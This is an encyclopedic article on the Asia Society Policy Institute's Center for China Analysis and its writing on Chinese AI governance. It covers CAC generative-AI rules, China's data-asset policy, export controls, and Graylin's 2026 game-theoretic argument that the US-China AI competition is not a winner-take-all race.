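# The Asia Society Policy Institute's Center for China Analysis and its work on Chinese AI governance

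## What the Center is and who writes on AI for it

The Asia Society Policy Institute's Center for China Analysis ("the Center") is a think tank with offices in New York and Washington that studies China's politics, economy, society and foreign relations. Some of its authors write about how China regulates AI, technology competition between China and the United States, and whether the two countries can cooperate on AI safety.

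The Policy Institute's parent, the Asia Society, is a nonprofit that John D. Rockefeller 3rd founded in 1956 to build ties between Asia and the West. The Society also runs arts and education programs, and the Policy Institute handles its policy work. Kevin Rudd, a China scholar and former prime minister of Australia, became the institute's first head in 2015. On its *Mission* page, the Asia Society calls the institute a "think-and-do tank," meaning that the staff write policy proposals and take them to the officials who might adopt them.

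The Center divides its research into five areas, which it calls pillars: China's internal politics; its economy and technology; its diplomacy and security; its climate and energy policy; and its society, including culture, health and education. AI has no pillar of its own, and most of the Center's work on it falls under economy and technology. The Center publishes far more about regulation, chips and diplomacy than about the technical work of making AI systems safe.

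### Launch and leadership

The Center opened on October 3, 2022, about two weeks before the Chinese Communist Party's 20th Congress. Rudd was its founding chair. The Asia Society (2022) appointed Bates Gill, an American scholar of Chinese security policy, as first executive director and Jing Qian, a longtime adviser to Rudd, as managing director. The day's program, Asia Society's *China's Future*, listed a keynote by Rudd, followed by his conversation with Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state. It then listed three public panels, none of them about AI. They covered the Party Congress, "guardrails" for US-China relations, and cooperation on climate and public health.

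Gill held the post until 2024, according to the Asia Society's *Dr. Bates Gill* profile, and Rudd left in 2023 to become Australia's ambassador in Washington. Qian, who cofounded the Center with Rudd, remains its managing director and leads its strategy, research and policy work. ChinaFile also lists him as a vice president of the Asia Society. His job includes running "Track 1.5" and "Track 2" dialogues, which are unofficial diplomatic talks. Serving officials join Track 1.5 talks in a private capacity, while Track 2 talks include only people outside government.

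In January 2026 the Asia Society (2026) announced that Rudd would return as its president and chief executive on March 31. He would also be president of the Policy Institute and take "a leading role" in the Center, though the announcement didn't give that role a title.

### Chips, censors and open models

AI moved up the agenda when the US Commerce Department announced broad export controls on advanced AI chips and chip-making tools for China on October 7, 2022, four days after the Center opened. Export controls are government limits on selling listed technology abroad, and Washington has revised these several times since. They target compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips working together for weeks or months. A government that can block sales of the best chips therefore has some influence over who can build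 such models, and the extent of that influence is one of the main disputes among people who write about Chinese AI.

ChatGPT was released at the end of November 2022, and by July 2023 China had a regulation for services of that kind. The lead regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), already policed what people in China could read and post online, and it had already written rules for the algorithms that recommend news and videos. This background largely explains why Chinese AI rules give so much attention to what content a model may produce.

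*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a set of dispatches from that year's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, defines an open-weight model as one whose trained parameters the developer releases for others to download, modify and deploy. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine its behavior. The developer may still keep the training data and methods private. Several leading Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, publish their weights. They cannot recall the files after release, and a company in Brazil or California can run a Chinese model on its own machines without using a Chinese service. Neither limits on chip sales nor rules for chatbots offered to the Chinese public prevent this.

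### The "inside-out" method

The Center describes its approach as "inside-out." Jing Qian and Jennifer Choo, the Center's director of research and strategy, explain the phrase in the preface to *China 2026* (2025), its latest annual report. They say an analyst should begin with how Chinese leaders, officials and institutions would explain their own choices, and only then ask what outsiders make of them. Their example is Xi Jinping's readiness to restrain private companies. They argue that this policy is easier to understand as an attempt to combine innovation with Party control, since it would make little sense if Xi's goal were the fastest possible growth.

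The preface adds three more principles. Authors should work from open sources, above all Party documents, speeches and media in Chinese, and compare these with statistics and company filings. They should treat politics, economics, society and foreign policy as connected, because the Politburo weighs them together. They should also consider how China's choices look from Brussels, Seoul, Taipei and the developing world as well as from Washington. The Center also seeks regular contact with counterpart institutions in other countries.

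The emphasis on Chinese sources is useful for AI because regulations, drafts, technical standards and the commentary on them appear first in Chinese, and often only in Chinese. But official texts record how the Party wants others to understand a decision, so an analyst who starts from them may mistake the justification for the motive. Qian and Choo address this risk by checking the texts against data on what actually happened. Not every author can do that. Alvin Wang Graylin's part of the 2026 conference report rests largely on conversations with people he does not name. Readers cannot check these conversations as they could a published regulation, but the conversations give a view of companies and officials that no document would.

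### Whose views they are

A standing notice on the Center's publications says that the Center for China Analysis and the Policy Institute "take no institutional positions on matters of public policy," and that each author is solely responsible for statements of fact as well as opinions. It is therefore a mistake to write that "the Center argues" for or against export controls, or to treat its name on a paper as an endorsement of the figures in it.

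Authors can and do recommend policies, and they also disagree with one another. In the 2026 conference report, Graylin finds that the risk of humans losing control of advanced AI is largely absent from the priorities of Chinese labs, while Paul Triolo, writing about the country's safety institutions, sees a major change in thinking under way. Neither passage can be taken as the Center's view. The same report includes an essay by Kristy Loke, a research fellow in the Machine Learning Alignment & Theory Scholars program, whom the editors introduce separately from the Center's own contributors.

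### The people who write on AI

Two of the relevant authors, Lizzi C. Lee and Lyle Morris, appear to be regular staff, since neither is labeled "non-resident," the Center's term for its many fellows who hold posts elsewhere. Lee is Fellow on Chinese Economy and leads the economy and technology pillar. She has a doctorate in economics from MIT and, according to her DigiChina profile, co-leads a project on how multinational companies handle China. Morris is Senior Fellow on Foreign Policy and National Security. He was a policy analyst at the RAND Corporation from 2011 to 2022 and country director for China in the Office of the Secretary of Defense from 2019 to 2021. He works on Taiwan and military affairs, which overlap only slightly with AI.

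The other four hold looser attachments, and they produced most of the AI writing that later sections examine.

Qiheng Chen wrote the 2024 paper on China's generative AI rules. The Asia Society's *Qiheng Chen* profile listed him that year as an Affiliated Researcher on Technology and Economy; in 2023 he had been a Non-Resident Junior Fellow (ChinaFile 2023). His main job was as a senior analyst at Compass Lexecon, an economic consultancy, where he worked on mergers and antitrust litigation, some involving chipmakers and technology platforms. He had also advised multinational companies on the regulatory and political risks of Chinese technology law, the body of law his paper analyzes. He has degrees in computer science and international affairs, a combination that is uncommon in this field and useful for reading technical rules.

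Paul Triolo is a Non-Resident Honorary Senior Fellow on Technology. He spent more than 25 years in the US government, much of it analyzing China's rise as a technology power, and is now a partner at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, a consultancy in Washington. He advises clients there in technology, finance and other sectors on political and regulatory matters in China and elsewhere, according to the DGA Group's *Paul Triolo* profile. Open to Debate's speaker biography, *Paul Triolo*, describes him as client lead for several large and medium-sized AI clients, including companies that develop AI, but neither source names the clients.

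Alvin Wang Graylin, who has the same title as Triolo, wrote the 2026 essay against treating AI as a race. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Alvin W. Graylin* profile lists senior roles at HTC, Intel, IBM and Trend Micro, four startups of his own and more than a hundred investments. He is a fellow at Stanford and lectures at MIT, and the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Alvin Wang Graylin* page adds that he advises governments and the leadership teams of Fortune 100 companies. Ran Guo, the last of the four, is an Affiliated Researcher who writes on data governance and the economics of AI in health care.

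The authors' outside careers account for much of what they offer. Triolo can have a Huawei engineer explain a new computing cluster to him at a Shanghai trade show and understand what he is seeing. But export controls and AI regulation also affect the business of the companies that such advisers serve. That does not make their arguments wrong, and nothing in these profiles connects a particular client to a particular conclusion, but it is a reason to look for the evidence behind a recommendation and to know who is making it. The bylines in the 2026 conference report give only the authors' titles at the Center, while Graylin says near the start of his essay on the AI race that he spent 35 years helping American multinationals build technology businesses in China.

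### Money

The public record on funding covers the Asia Society Policy Institute as a whole. Under its *Institutional Independence Policy*, the institute keeps exclusive control over the content and conclusions of its projects, and donors gain no right to shape, review or revise the work they fund. The policy addresses donors, not outside fellows' own clients, so readers depend on what the fellows choose to disclose about those clients.

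The Asia Society Policy Institute has also published an undated list of its supporters. It includes companies such as Airbnb, Facebook, GE and the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates, as well as the Carnegie Corporation, the Ford and MacArthur foundations, Japan's finance ministry and the government of the Australian state of Victoria. The list is probably older than the Center, because it uses the name "Facebook, Inc.," which the company dropped in October 2021. It doesn't show who funds the Center's work on AI today.

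### What the Center publishes

The Center's most frequent publication is *China 5*, a newsletter of five short signed items, each with a paragraph on what happened and another on why it matters. It covers AI only occasionally. The May 8, 2026 issue, for example, covered Beijing's legal measures against US sanctions, a call between the two countries' foreign ministers, the Taiwanese president's trip to Eswatini, jet fuel for Australia and a letter from Xi to young people.

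The Center publishes *Econ & Tech Insights* every two weeks for business leaders and policymakers. Its *Economy, Technology, & AI* page lists the publication alongside *China's DeepSeek Moment*, a series on whether US restrictions are slowing China down or speeding up its innovation. DeepSeek is the Chinese company whose cheap and capable open-weight models alarmed American investors in early 2025. Another publication, *PLA Watch*, covers China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army.

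The annual *What to Watch* report is the most structured of the series. Its third edition, *China 2026*, has twelve chapters, and each gives a baseline forecast, an alternative and a less likely "wildcard" for an open question. No chapter is about AI alone, but the subject comes up in some of them. For example, Neil Thomas and Lobsang Tsering predict that China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 will put more weight on AI, biotechnology and advanced manufacturing because Xi wants to close the technological gap with the United States.

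A different unit of the Asia Society, the Center on U.S.-China Relations, publishes the online magazine *ChinaFile*, according to the Society's page on the magazine. *ChinaFile* has carried its own discussions of AI governance and raises its own grants and donations. Chris Li, who took part in its discussion *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* with the researcher Emmie Hine, is also an honorary fellow at the Center for China Analysis.

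The Center publishes its sustained arguments in issue papers, which are long, signed studies of a single question. Chen's 2024 paper on how China regulates generative AI is one of them.

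## The 2024 paper on China's generative AI rules, and later work on data

The Asia Society published Qiheng Chen's issue paper, *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, on February 7, 2024. China had no general law on AI at the time, so Chen based his analysis on three CAC regulations, especially the changes between the draft and final text of the newest one. He concluded that Beijing's first priority is control over information, and that it will compromise on much else to help its AI companies catch up. The Asia Society (2024) announced the paper as the first of two, with the second to cover global AI governance.

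### Three CAC regulations

The rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022. Online shops were charging different customers different prices, delivery platforms were using algorithms to exploit their couriers, and the public resented both. The CAC responded with a registry. Companies whose algorithms can sway public opinion or mobilize people must tell the regulator what the service is, what field it serves and what type of algorithm it uses, and must submit their own evaluation of it. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describe another motive, which was that personalized feeds were replacing the top stories that officials had approved. They say the rules had some practical effect, since platforms added a way to switch recommendations off. They consider other clauses, including a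 duty to "actively transmit positive energy," too vague to enforce.

The deep synthesis rules followed in January 2023. "Deep synthesis" is the Chinese legal term for using generative algorithms to produce text, images, sound, video or virtual scenes. The CAC acted because deepfakes were spreading online and feeding fraud. Providers must label synthetic material and are responsible for protecting any personal information in their training data. Chen calls these duties the bedrock of China's later approach. But the rules were already outdated, because the CAC had written them with fake images in mind and ChatGPT, released weeks earlier, could do far more.

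The CAC issued the Interim Measures in July 2023 in response to ChatGPT and the many Chinese companies building rivals to it. The measures bar generative AI services open to the public from producing content contrary to "core socialist values." They also require providers to undergo a security review, register their algorithms, label output, and obtain training data legally. Chatbot providers thus had to use the registry that the CAC had built for shopping and news feeds. Before April 2023, 85 percent of new entries were recommendation or search algorithms. By the time Chen wrote, the number of generative algorithms had grown more than tenfold, and 16 of them were Chinese providers' large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT.

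### How the draft changed

The CAC published a draft of the Interim Measures in April 2023 and the final text three months later. Chen bases his case for what he calls an "innovation bias" mainly on the differences between the two.

The final text exempts research and development and any service that a company doesn't offer to the public, such as a model that a bank builds for its own analysts. The draft gave providers three months to retrain a model after learning that it produced forbidden content. This would have been expensive, particularly for companies still supporting older models. The final text drops the deadline and accepts other methods, such as filtering. The draft also required providers to "prevent fake information," while the final text requires them to "enhance transparency and reduce harmful fake information." Language models sometimes invent facts when they are uncertain,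 and no developer knew how to stop this entirely, so every provider would have violated the draft if it were read literally.

The China Project's article from that July, *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation*, also discusses the signatures. The CAC had issued the draft alone. The National Development and Reform Commission (China's economic planning agency) and the Ministry of Science and Technology also signed the final version, and both were listed above the industry and police ministries. Singer and Sheehan explain that the order of signatures is one measure of an agency's influence, and that the planning agency came second only to the CAC. They also describe the lobbying over the draft, which had required "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" in all training data and outputs, an effectively impossible standard. Chinese scholars held roundtables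 and published proposed amendments, while Baidu, which had just released its own chatbot to invited users, quietly pressed for similar changes.

Officials did soften the rules, and two independent accounts agree on this. But the softening is weaker evidence of how strict the requirements ended up being, since Singer and Sheehan call the technical standards that followed "highly burdensome," though clearer than before. Chen's other main piece of evidence is weaker. In late 2023 the Beijing Internet Court recognized copyright in an AI-generated image because a person had adjusted the prompts and settings, whereas the US Copyright Office had declined to protect such works. Chen treats the ruling as a sign of Beijing's pro-growth stance, but it was one court's decision on existing copyright law, and he adds the condition "if upheld."

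### What officials check, and what they left open

No Chinese regulation had formally set out a risk-based system, in which heavier duties apply to more dangerous uses. Chen infers one from the timing of the checks. A public chatbot must go through a security review and registration, which exist mainly to protect the Party's control of information. The Interim Measures also ban algorithmic discrimination and tell providers to prevent it throughout the life of a system, but providers audit themselves, and no outside body has to certify compliance. In 2023, The China Project had described the measures as formally adopting a risk-based framework nationwide, but Chen's more cautious reading fits the text better. Singer and Sheehan offer some support for that reading, reporting that when the CAC's specialist teams tested models, they focused strongly on whether the models gave acceptable answers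 to politically sensitive questions.

Chen found two gaps in the Interim Measures. They use one word, "providers," for companies that develop a general-purpose model and for companies that build products on top of it. A small company that builds a tutoring app on a large company's model, for example, must disclose information that affects users' trust. This could include how the model was trained, which the large company may refuse to share because it is a trade secret. The large company may also use its bargaining power to shift legal responsibility to the small one by contract. Chen thought the market might correct some of this, because app makers would prefer models with built-in compliance tools.

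The other gap concerns open-source models. A company that sells access to a model through an API, which lets customers send requests to the company's servers, can see how customers use the model and cut them off. A developer who posts a model for download can do neither, yet the Interim Measures do not distinguish between the two. Chen accepted that hobbyists and students should document their training data, but he thought that registration, certification and continuing maintenance would be too much for them and might discourage them from releasing anything. The ambiguity did not stop large companies, since DeepSeek and Alibaba went on to release some of the world's most capable open-weight models, but their releases don't show how the rules affected the unpaid developers Chen worried about most.

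### The AI Law that didn't arrive

In June 2023 the State Council, China's cabinet, put a comprehensive AI Law on its legislative plan, and Chen reported that a first draft might not appear until late 2024. In July 2025, Singer and Sheehan wrote that China had delayed the law and chosen incremental changes to its existing rules instead. China still had no comprehensive law in June 2026, when *ChinaFile* published the discussion that included Hine and Li.

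The date Chen had relayed for the law proved wrong, but the CAC kept writing a targeted rule for each problem as it came up, as he had described. TC260, a technical standards body associated with the CAC, drafted detailed security requirements for generative AI services. In March 2025 regulators adopted labeling measures, in force from that September, which require a visible notice on AI-generated content and a hidden tag in the file's metadata. A national standard on labeling methods came with them. Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025), a guide for lawyers, notes that this standard is compulsory, which is uncommon in this field.

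Singer and Sheehan would explain the softer rules of 2023 differently, as part of a cycle in Chinese AI policy. In their account, leaders loosen control to encourage growth when they feel technologically weak, and tighten it when they feel strong. Light regulation from 2017 gave way to a crackdown on technology companies in 2020, when Chinese facial recognition led the world and the economy could absorb the damage. ChatGPT then showed that China had fallen behind, just as growth slumped and US chip controls arrived, and officials relaxed control again. Nearly all of Chen's evidence comes from 2023, the first full year of that relaxation, so he could not have told whether the preference for innovation would last.

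The difference matters for predicting what happens once Beijing regains its confidence, as it did after DeepSeek's breakthrough in early 2025. If the cycle holds, control should tighten. Singer and Sheehan cite the labeling rules, reports that provincial officials were screening DeepSeek's would-be investors, and reports that some of its staff had surrendered their passports. However, companies filed 238 generative AI services with the CAC in 2024, up from 64 in 2023, and the labeling rules are as much a continuation of the 2023 deep synthesis rules as a new turn toward control. The theory also rests on only three completed phases since 2017. Singer and Sheehan concede that its two drivers, technological confidence and economic growth, were by 2025 pushing policy in opposite directions for the first time, which makes Beijing harder to predict.

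### Scholars' drafts and labor rulings

While the official law stalled, three groups of Chinese legal scholars wrote their own versions, which address the gaps Chen identified. One contributor to the *ChinaFile* discussion compares them. Chen had already singled out the Model Law from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research body, because officials respect the academy. The Model Law would require licenses for applications on a high-risk list. The other two versions come from the China University of Political Science and Law and from Nanjing University.

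All three distinguish between actors that the Interim Measures group together. Under the Political Science and Law draft, the company behind a foundation model shares full liability with those downstream if it knew, or should have known, that someone was misusing the model, but open-source developers get exemptions. The Model Law makes providers prove they were not at fault, and holds developers liable for specific failures such as inadequate safety testing. Nanjing's version divides liability among developers, providers, deployers and users according to fault, control and contribution to the harm.

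The Model Law's copyright rules also favor open source. Developers of foundation models could train on published works without permission if they paid for them and let authors opt out, while open-source developers would pay nothing. Going beyond Chen's topics, the Model Law would also penalize companies that retaliate against whistleblowers and require that users be able to revoke an AI agent's authority to act for them.

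None of this is binding, but there is a precedent in China's privacy law. Zhang Xinbao, a law professor at Renmin University, led a scholars' draft of that law in 2019 and took part in the whole legislative process. The law adopted in 2021 somewhat resembles the draft.

Lizzi Lee also took part in the *ChinaFile* discussion, according to ChinaFile's *Lizzi C. Lee* page. One comment in the discussion describes two recent disputes over dismissals. In Hangzhou, a man supervised quality control for a large language model until his employer upgraded the system and argued that AI could now do much of his work. The company offered him a lower-paid job and fired him when he refused. The court found the dismissal illegal and ordered compensation. In a similar Beijing case, the employer called replacement by AI a "major change in objective circumstances." An arbitration commission disagreed because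 the company had chosen to adopt AI as a business decision, without being forced to by an outside shock.

The two decisions affect what a company owes a worker whose job it automates, but they do not prevent it from automating the job. Chinese lawyers told the contributor that employers should increasingly expect to consider reassignment, retraining and extra compensation. Two rulings are a weak basis for a national rule, but they address AI's effect on employment, which none of Chen's three regulations addresses directly.

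### Data on the balance sheet

AI developers in China must obtain training data legally, which is expensive and favors companies that already hold a lot of it. Chen's paper also touches on this problem, and his colleagues later took it up. In December 2023 the new National Data Administration proposed a three-year plan to create shared databases and better training sets. The plan is part of a policy, begun in 2020, of treating data as a "factor of production" alongside land, labor, capital and technology.

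Ran Guo and Lee have written and spoken about the most unusual part of this policy, which lets companies record data as an asset. Ordinarily, a company that spends 10 million yuan building a database for its own use deducts that sum from its profits as an expense. Under Ministry of Finance rules in force since January 2024, a Chinese company can instead enter the database on its balance sheet, as an intangible asset if it plans to use or license the data, or as inventory if it plans to sell it. This makes the company look richer and its costs look lower. But the entry is based on what the data cost to produce, even if nobody has offered to buy it.

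China Unicom, a state-owned mobile operator, was an early adopter. The CAREC Institute (2024), a research body for economic cooperation in Central Asia, described the company's data assets, then worth about 85 million yuan on its books, as databases and models that support its existing data products. By early 2025 their book value had reached 204 million yuan ($28 million), according to Lee's article for the technology news site Rest of World, *China wants tech companies to monetize data, but few are buying in*. Guo, who had done field research on the policy in China, told Lee that even Unicom was probably responding more to political pressure than to any economic incentive. The company did not reply to Lee's request for comment.

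Guo attributes the slow uptake to practical obstacles. Before listing its data, a company must pay for secure storage and show that it obtained the data legally, a process he called "costly and complex," and some data still will not qualify. Smaller companies may be unable to afford this, and large private ones prefer to keep their data to themselves. The Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub's *China is Making Data an Asset* (2025), the notice for a March 2025 webinar with Lee and Guo, adds the difficulty of valuing data.

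Later figures mostly support Guo. Wang's *Chinese Listed Firms Include Data Assets in Financial Reports for First Time* (2024) reported that 25 listed companies declared data assets in the first quarter of 2024 and that seven of them soon issued corrections. By December 2025 the number had risen to 136, with data assets totaling 3.8 billion yuan, according to *The People's Republic of Data* (2026), a staff brief from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. That averages about 28 million yuan per company, and Caixin Global's *China's Rush to Financialize Data Runs Ahead of the Market* (2026) likewise found that only a few large technology and telecom companies reported more than 100 million. Another 417 unlisted companies had declared data assets by March 2026, and over 300 of those were local state-owned enterprises.

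Political pressure would explain that pattern, but so would debt. Local governments borrow through companies they set up for the purpose, and an extra asset makes such a company look healthier to lenders. Some also issued bonds backed by data. Issuance totaled 20 billion yuan by May 2026, although most of the bonds relied on other income for repayment. In June, regulators stopped approving new ones because local governments were using them to get around Beijing's borrowing limits.

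### Selling, sharing and franchising data

A balance-sheet entry would mean more if companies could sell the data, and China has been building exchanges for that purpose since 2015, when the first opened in Guiyang. The Commission's staff describe a data economy that is "beginning to flourish," though their own numbers are less encouraging. They report that the share of data transactions passing through official exchanges rose from under 5 percent in 2021 to around 20 percent in 2024, but this includes deals that the parties only registered there. The exchanges in Guiyang, Shenzhen, Shanghai and Beijing together reported about 10 billion yuan of trade in 2023, while estimates of the whole market exceed 200 billion yuan a year. Much of what the exchanges offer is duplicated or of poor quality, and companies with valuable data generally prefer to negotiate with a buyer they know.

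Trusted data spaces may suit such companies better. These are controlled environments in which organizations share data with chosen partners under agreed conditions, without offering it for general sale. The Jamestown Foundation's *'Trusted Data Spaces'* gives the example of a manufacturer that shares design documents and operating data with its suppliers. The government's plan covers spaces for individual enterprises, whole industries, cities, individuals and cross-border exchange. China aims to have more than 100 of these spaces by 2028, according to Zheng's *China aims for more than 100 'trusted data spaces' by 2028*.

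The state also holds a great deal of data. Local governments publish some of it free and franchise some of it, granting a company exclusive rights to build products from it. Franchising is the third subject in the title of Guo's February 2026 paper for the institute, *Assetizing, Trading, Franchising*. Citing Guo, the Commission's staff compare the legal arrangement to the way China handles urban land, which the state owns and others pay to use. Chinese policy recognizes rights to hold data, to process it and to manage products made from it, but leaves open who owns the data. Collectors can therefore start making money before ownership is settled, but they have no assurance that their rights will last. Another risk is that the holder of an exclusive franchise may simply charge others for access to something the public paid for.

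In October 2026 Beijing created China National Data Group, a central state-owned company whose tasks include supplying high-quality training data to the AI industry, according to Xinhua's *China establishes data-focused new central SOE to unlock data value* (2026). In *China's National Data Group*, Stokols (2026) sees it as an attempt to consolidate scattered local exchanges and provincial data companies. China Unicom owns 15 percent of the group, whose chairman, Jian Qin, used to be Unicom's general manager.

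## The 2026 argument that AI is not a race with one winner

In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, published on May 1, 2026, Alvin Wang Graylin disputes an idea that he believes drives American policy. The idea is that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do most of the thinking people do, will gain a "decisive strategic advantage" over the other, possibly a permanent one. Anyone who believes this has good reason to spend enormous sums on AI and to keep the best chips away from China. Graylin accepts that the competition and the security risks are real, but he thinks the idea rests on weak assumptions.

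### No finish line and no lasting lead

Graylin argues that AI has no finish line because it improves continuously and in many directions, so no single threshold makes its owner all-powerful. He also argues that rivals will copy whatever the leader builds, and notes that America's monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. That comparison also supports his opponents' case, because four years is longer than the time between ChatGPT's release and his essay, and a country that had the strongest AI to itself for that long could do a great deal with it.

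He also doubts that the United States can preserve its lead by denying China compute. By his account, the gap between the two countries' best models, once estimated at 12 to 14 months, had shrunk to two or three while Washington was tightening its export controls. The controls therefore did not stop China from catching up, though they may have slowed it.

Graylin also doesn't expect one winner to take the whole market, because he thinks models are becoming commodities. In 2025 the most-used model in Cursor, a coding tool, changed almost every month. Chinese models released around Lunar New Year 2026 came within a few percent of the best American ones, at about a tenth of the API price. Alibaba's Qwen models had been downloaded more than 700 million times and adapted into more than 180,000 variants. Downloads don't show how many people use a model, but ByteDance's chatbot Doubao had over 100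 million daily users. Graylin concludes that once good models are cheap and plentiful, the advantage goes to whoever makes the most use of them across the economy.

The price advantage of Chinese models varies. *Red Lines*, a hawkish report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, puts it as high as 17 times, according to Huxiu's Chinese version (2026). Yet when Moonshot released Kimi K3 that July, it cost only 40 percent less than Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which it narrowly outranked, as Axios reported in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The discount may shrink as Chinese models catch up with the best ones.

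Graylin sorts competition into four types. In a simple race, competitors chase a benchmark score, and the lead changes monthly. An arms race depends on secrecy and denial, which he considers hopeless for a technology that spreads as easily as AI. An innovation race, such as the one in robotics, has many rounds and many winners. A platform race never ends, and competitors succeed by getting developers and countries to build on their technology. He thinks the United States has focused on the simple race and the arms race, while China competes in innovation and platforms, where it has strengths that chip controls do not affect. China accounts for 54 percent of the world's industrial robot installations, for instance.

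Graylin attributes this to the companies' own goals rather than a master plan. Alibaba released Qwen's weights to sell cloud services, DeepSeek wanted to attract researchers, and MiniMax wanted developers to build on its models. He concedes that the state can still direct these companies when it thinks critical interests are at stake.

He argues that armed forces need tested and certified models more than the newest ones. American accreditation for national security use can take over 12 months, so a laboratory lead of a few months may disappear before any soldier uses the model. This is a good point about ordinary procurement, but it is less reassuring about cyberattacks, where an intelligence agency might use a new model long before the army certified it.

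### The Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma

Graylin argues for cooperation using two examples from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. He writes that Washington acts as if it were in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but that a Stag Hunt is the better model.

In the Stag Hunt, two hunters who work together can catch a stag, which feeds each of them for a month. Either can catch a hare alone and eat for a week, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. The table shows these payoffs in weeks of food, next to textbook scores for a Prisoner's Dilemma.

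| Your choice | Your payoff if the other side cooperates | Your payoff if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt: hunt the stag | 4 | 0 |
| Stag Hunt: hunt hares | 1 | 1 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: defect | 5 | 1 |

If *p* is the chance that the other hunter goes for the stag, hunting the stag brings an average of 4*p* weeks of food, while hunting hares brings one week for certain. Cooperation is therefore worthwhile once *p* exceeds one quarter. Neither hunter gains by switching alone when both hunt the stag or when both hunt hares, so two hunters who doubt each other can get stuck hunting hares. Talking helps because it can raise *p*. The threshold is the value of a hare divided by the value of a stag, so cooperation is harder to justify when hares are worth more. If a hare were worth three weeks of food, you would need to be more than 75 percent confident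 that your partner would hunt the stag.

In a single Prisoner's Dilemma, talking achieves much less. Defecting scores higher whatever the other side does (5 against 3, or 1 against 0), so both defect and get 1 each when they could have had 3. Repeating the game can change this. Suppose one player uses tit for tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the other side's last move, and that after each round there is a probability *d* of another. Steady cooperation with this player scores 3/(1 − *d*) in total. Constant defection scores 5 once and then 1 a round, which is worse if *d* is above one half. An opponent could also alternate between defecting and cooperating, scoring 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for a total of 5/(1 − *d*²). Cooperation matches that only when *d* reaches two thirds.

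Graylin calls tit for tat "the mathematically optimal strategy" when players meet repeatedly and can see each other's moves. This is too strong, because no strategy is best against every opponent. Against someone who always cooperates, constant defection earns 5 points a round and tit for tat earns only 3. Tit for tat also works badly when players make mistakes. If two players use it and one misreads a cooperative move as a defection, they fall into alternating retaliation and average 2.5 points a round instead of 3. Misreadings are likely between Washington and Beijing, because neither can easily observe a training run on rented chips in a third country.

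A bigger problem with the Stag Hunt is that its rules forbid a lone hunter from catching the stag. In Graylin's version the stag is superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, and the United States is chasing it alone while China collects hares. But one country might well build superintelligence alone, as believers in a decisive advantage expect. If a lone attempt has a 50 percent chance of success and sole possession would be worth 10, the attempt is worth 5 on average, more than the 4 from sharing, so there is no longer a reason to cooperate. If the attempt also carries a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe valued at minus 20, its value falls to 3 and sharing wins again. These numbers are invented, but the real dispute is over how likely a lone attempt is to work, how much it would bring, and how dangerous it would be, and choosing a different game does not settle those questions.

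Graylin partly allows for this. He says a more accurate model would combine a repeated Stag Hunt for commercial markets with a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma for national security. He also wants the two countries to start by spreading useful AI through their economies (the hares) and to pursue superintelligence (the stag) together later, when they understand its risks better. Until then, each would face another Prisoner's Dilemma, because it would have to trust that the other wasn't secretly pursuing superintelligence.

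### What Graylin would have Washington do

He mainly recommends narrowing export controls to real military threats and to weapons risks such as cyber, biological and nuclear attacks. He writes that the current effort to stop China from building any frontier model is "both unenforceable and counterproductive." It pushes China to make its own chips and takes customers away from American companies and their allies. He allows that some controls could buy time if the two countries went to war.

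He also proposes replacing the arms-race mentality with that of the Space Race, which produced GPS and other widely used technology. The comparison fits poorly with his claim that AI has no finish line, since most people remember who reached the Moon first. In practice, he means better health care and other public benefits, moderate safety rules for American companies, and American open-weight models good enough to compete with Chinese ones. Amazon released an open-weight model, Ergo, on December 1, 2026, but Raschka found in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that it was still about three months behind the best Chinese one.

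The last recommendation is to open channels with China and other countries on AI safety, by analogy with hunters, who have to talk before they enter the forest.

### The chips on show in Shanghai

In July, Graylin and Paul Triolo looked at Chinese hardware at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference. People who work with Huawei's AI chips told Graylin that the chips were roughly two generations behind the international leaders, and one rated them below Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022. Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese companies still trained their leading models largely on Nvidia's Blackwell-generation chips, which they accessed through partners outside China. Adapting a model to Chinese chips also takes engineers' time.

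Huawei compensates for weak chips by connecting many of them. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, on display for the first time, links up to 8,192 chips with fast connections and shared memory addresses, so that they behave more like one computer. Triolo expects it to be especially useful for running models at high volume and for training "mixture-of-experts" models, which divide work among specialized parts of the network and therefore move a lot of data between chips. Graylin is less enthusiastic, calling the approach expensive but viable for speeding up training and much less effective at lowering the cost of each answer a model gives.

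Triolo did not expect a rush to buy the Atlas. The full system wasn't due until the last quarter of 2026, and he thought its first users would be Huawei, state-backed cloud companies, telecom operators and others that need an entirely Chinese system. If Moonshot could get thousands of Nvidia Blackwell chips, it would probably keep its main training on Nvidia, whose software is more mature and lets researchers work faster. Zhipu, or Z.AI, had already trained a version of its GLM-5.2 model on Huawei chips. Triolo thought the Atlas could be "a game changer" once the leading developers had tested it.

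After the conference, Graylin judged the controls more favorably than he had in May, though he described the policy as "working narrowly while losing ground more broadly." He wrote that the controls impose measurable costs and that Chinese labs are not cleanly circumventing them at the frontier. But he thought the labs had adapted so thoroughly that further tightening would achieve less, while damaging trust and costing American companies revenue.

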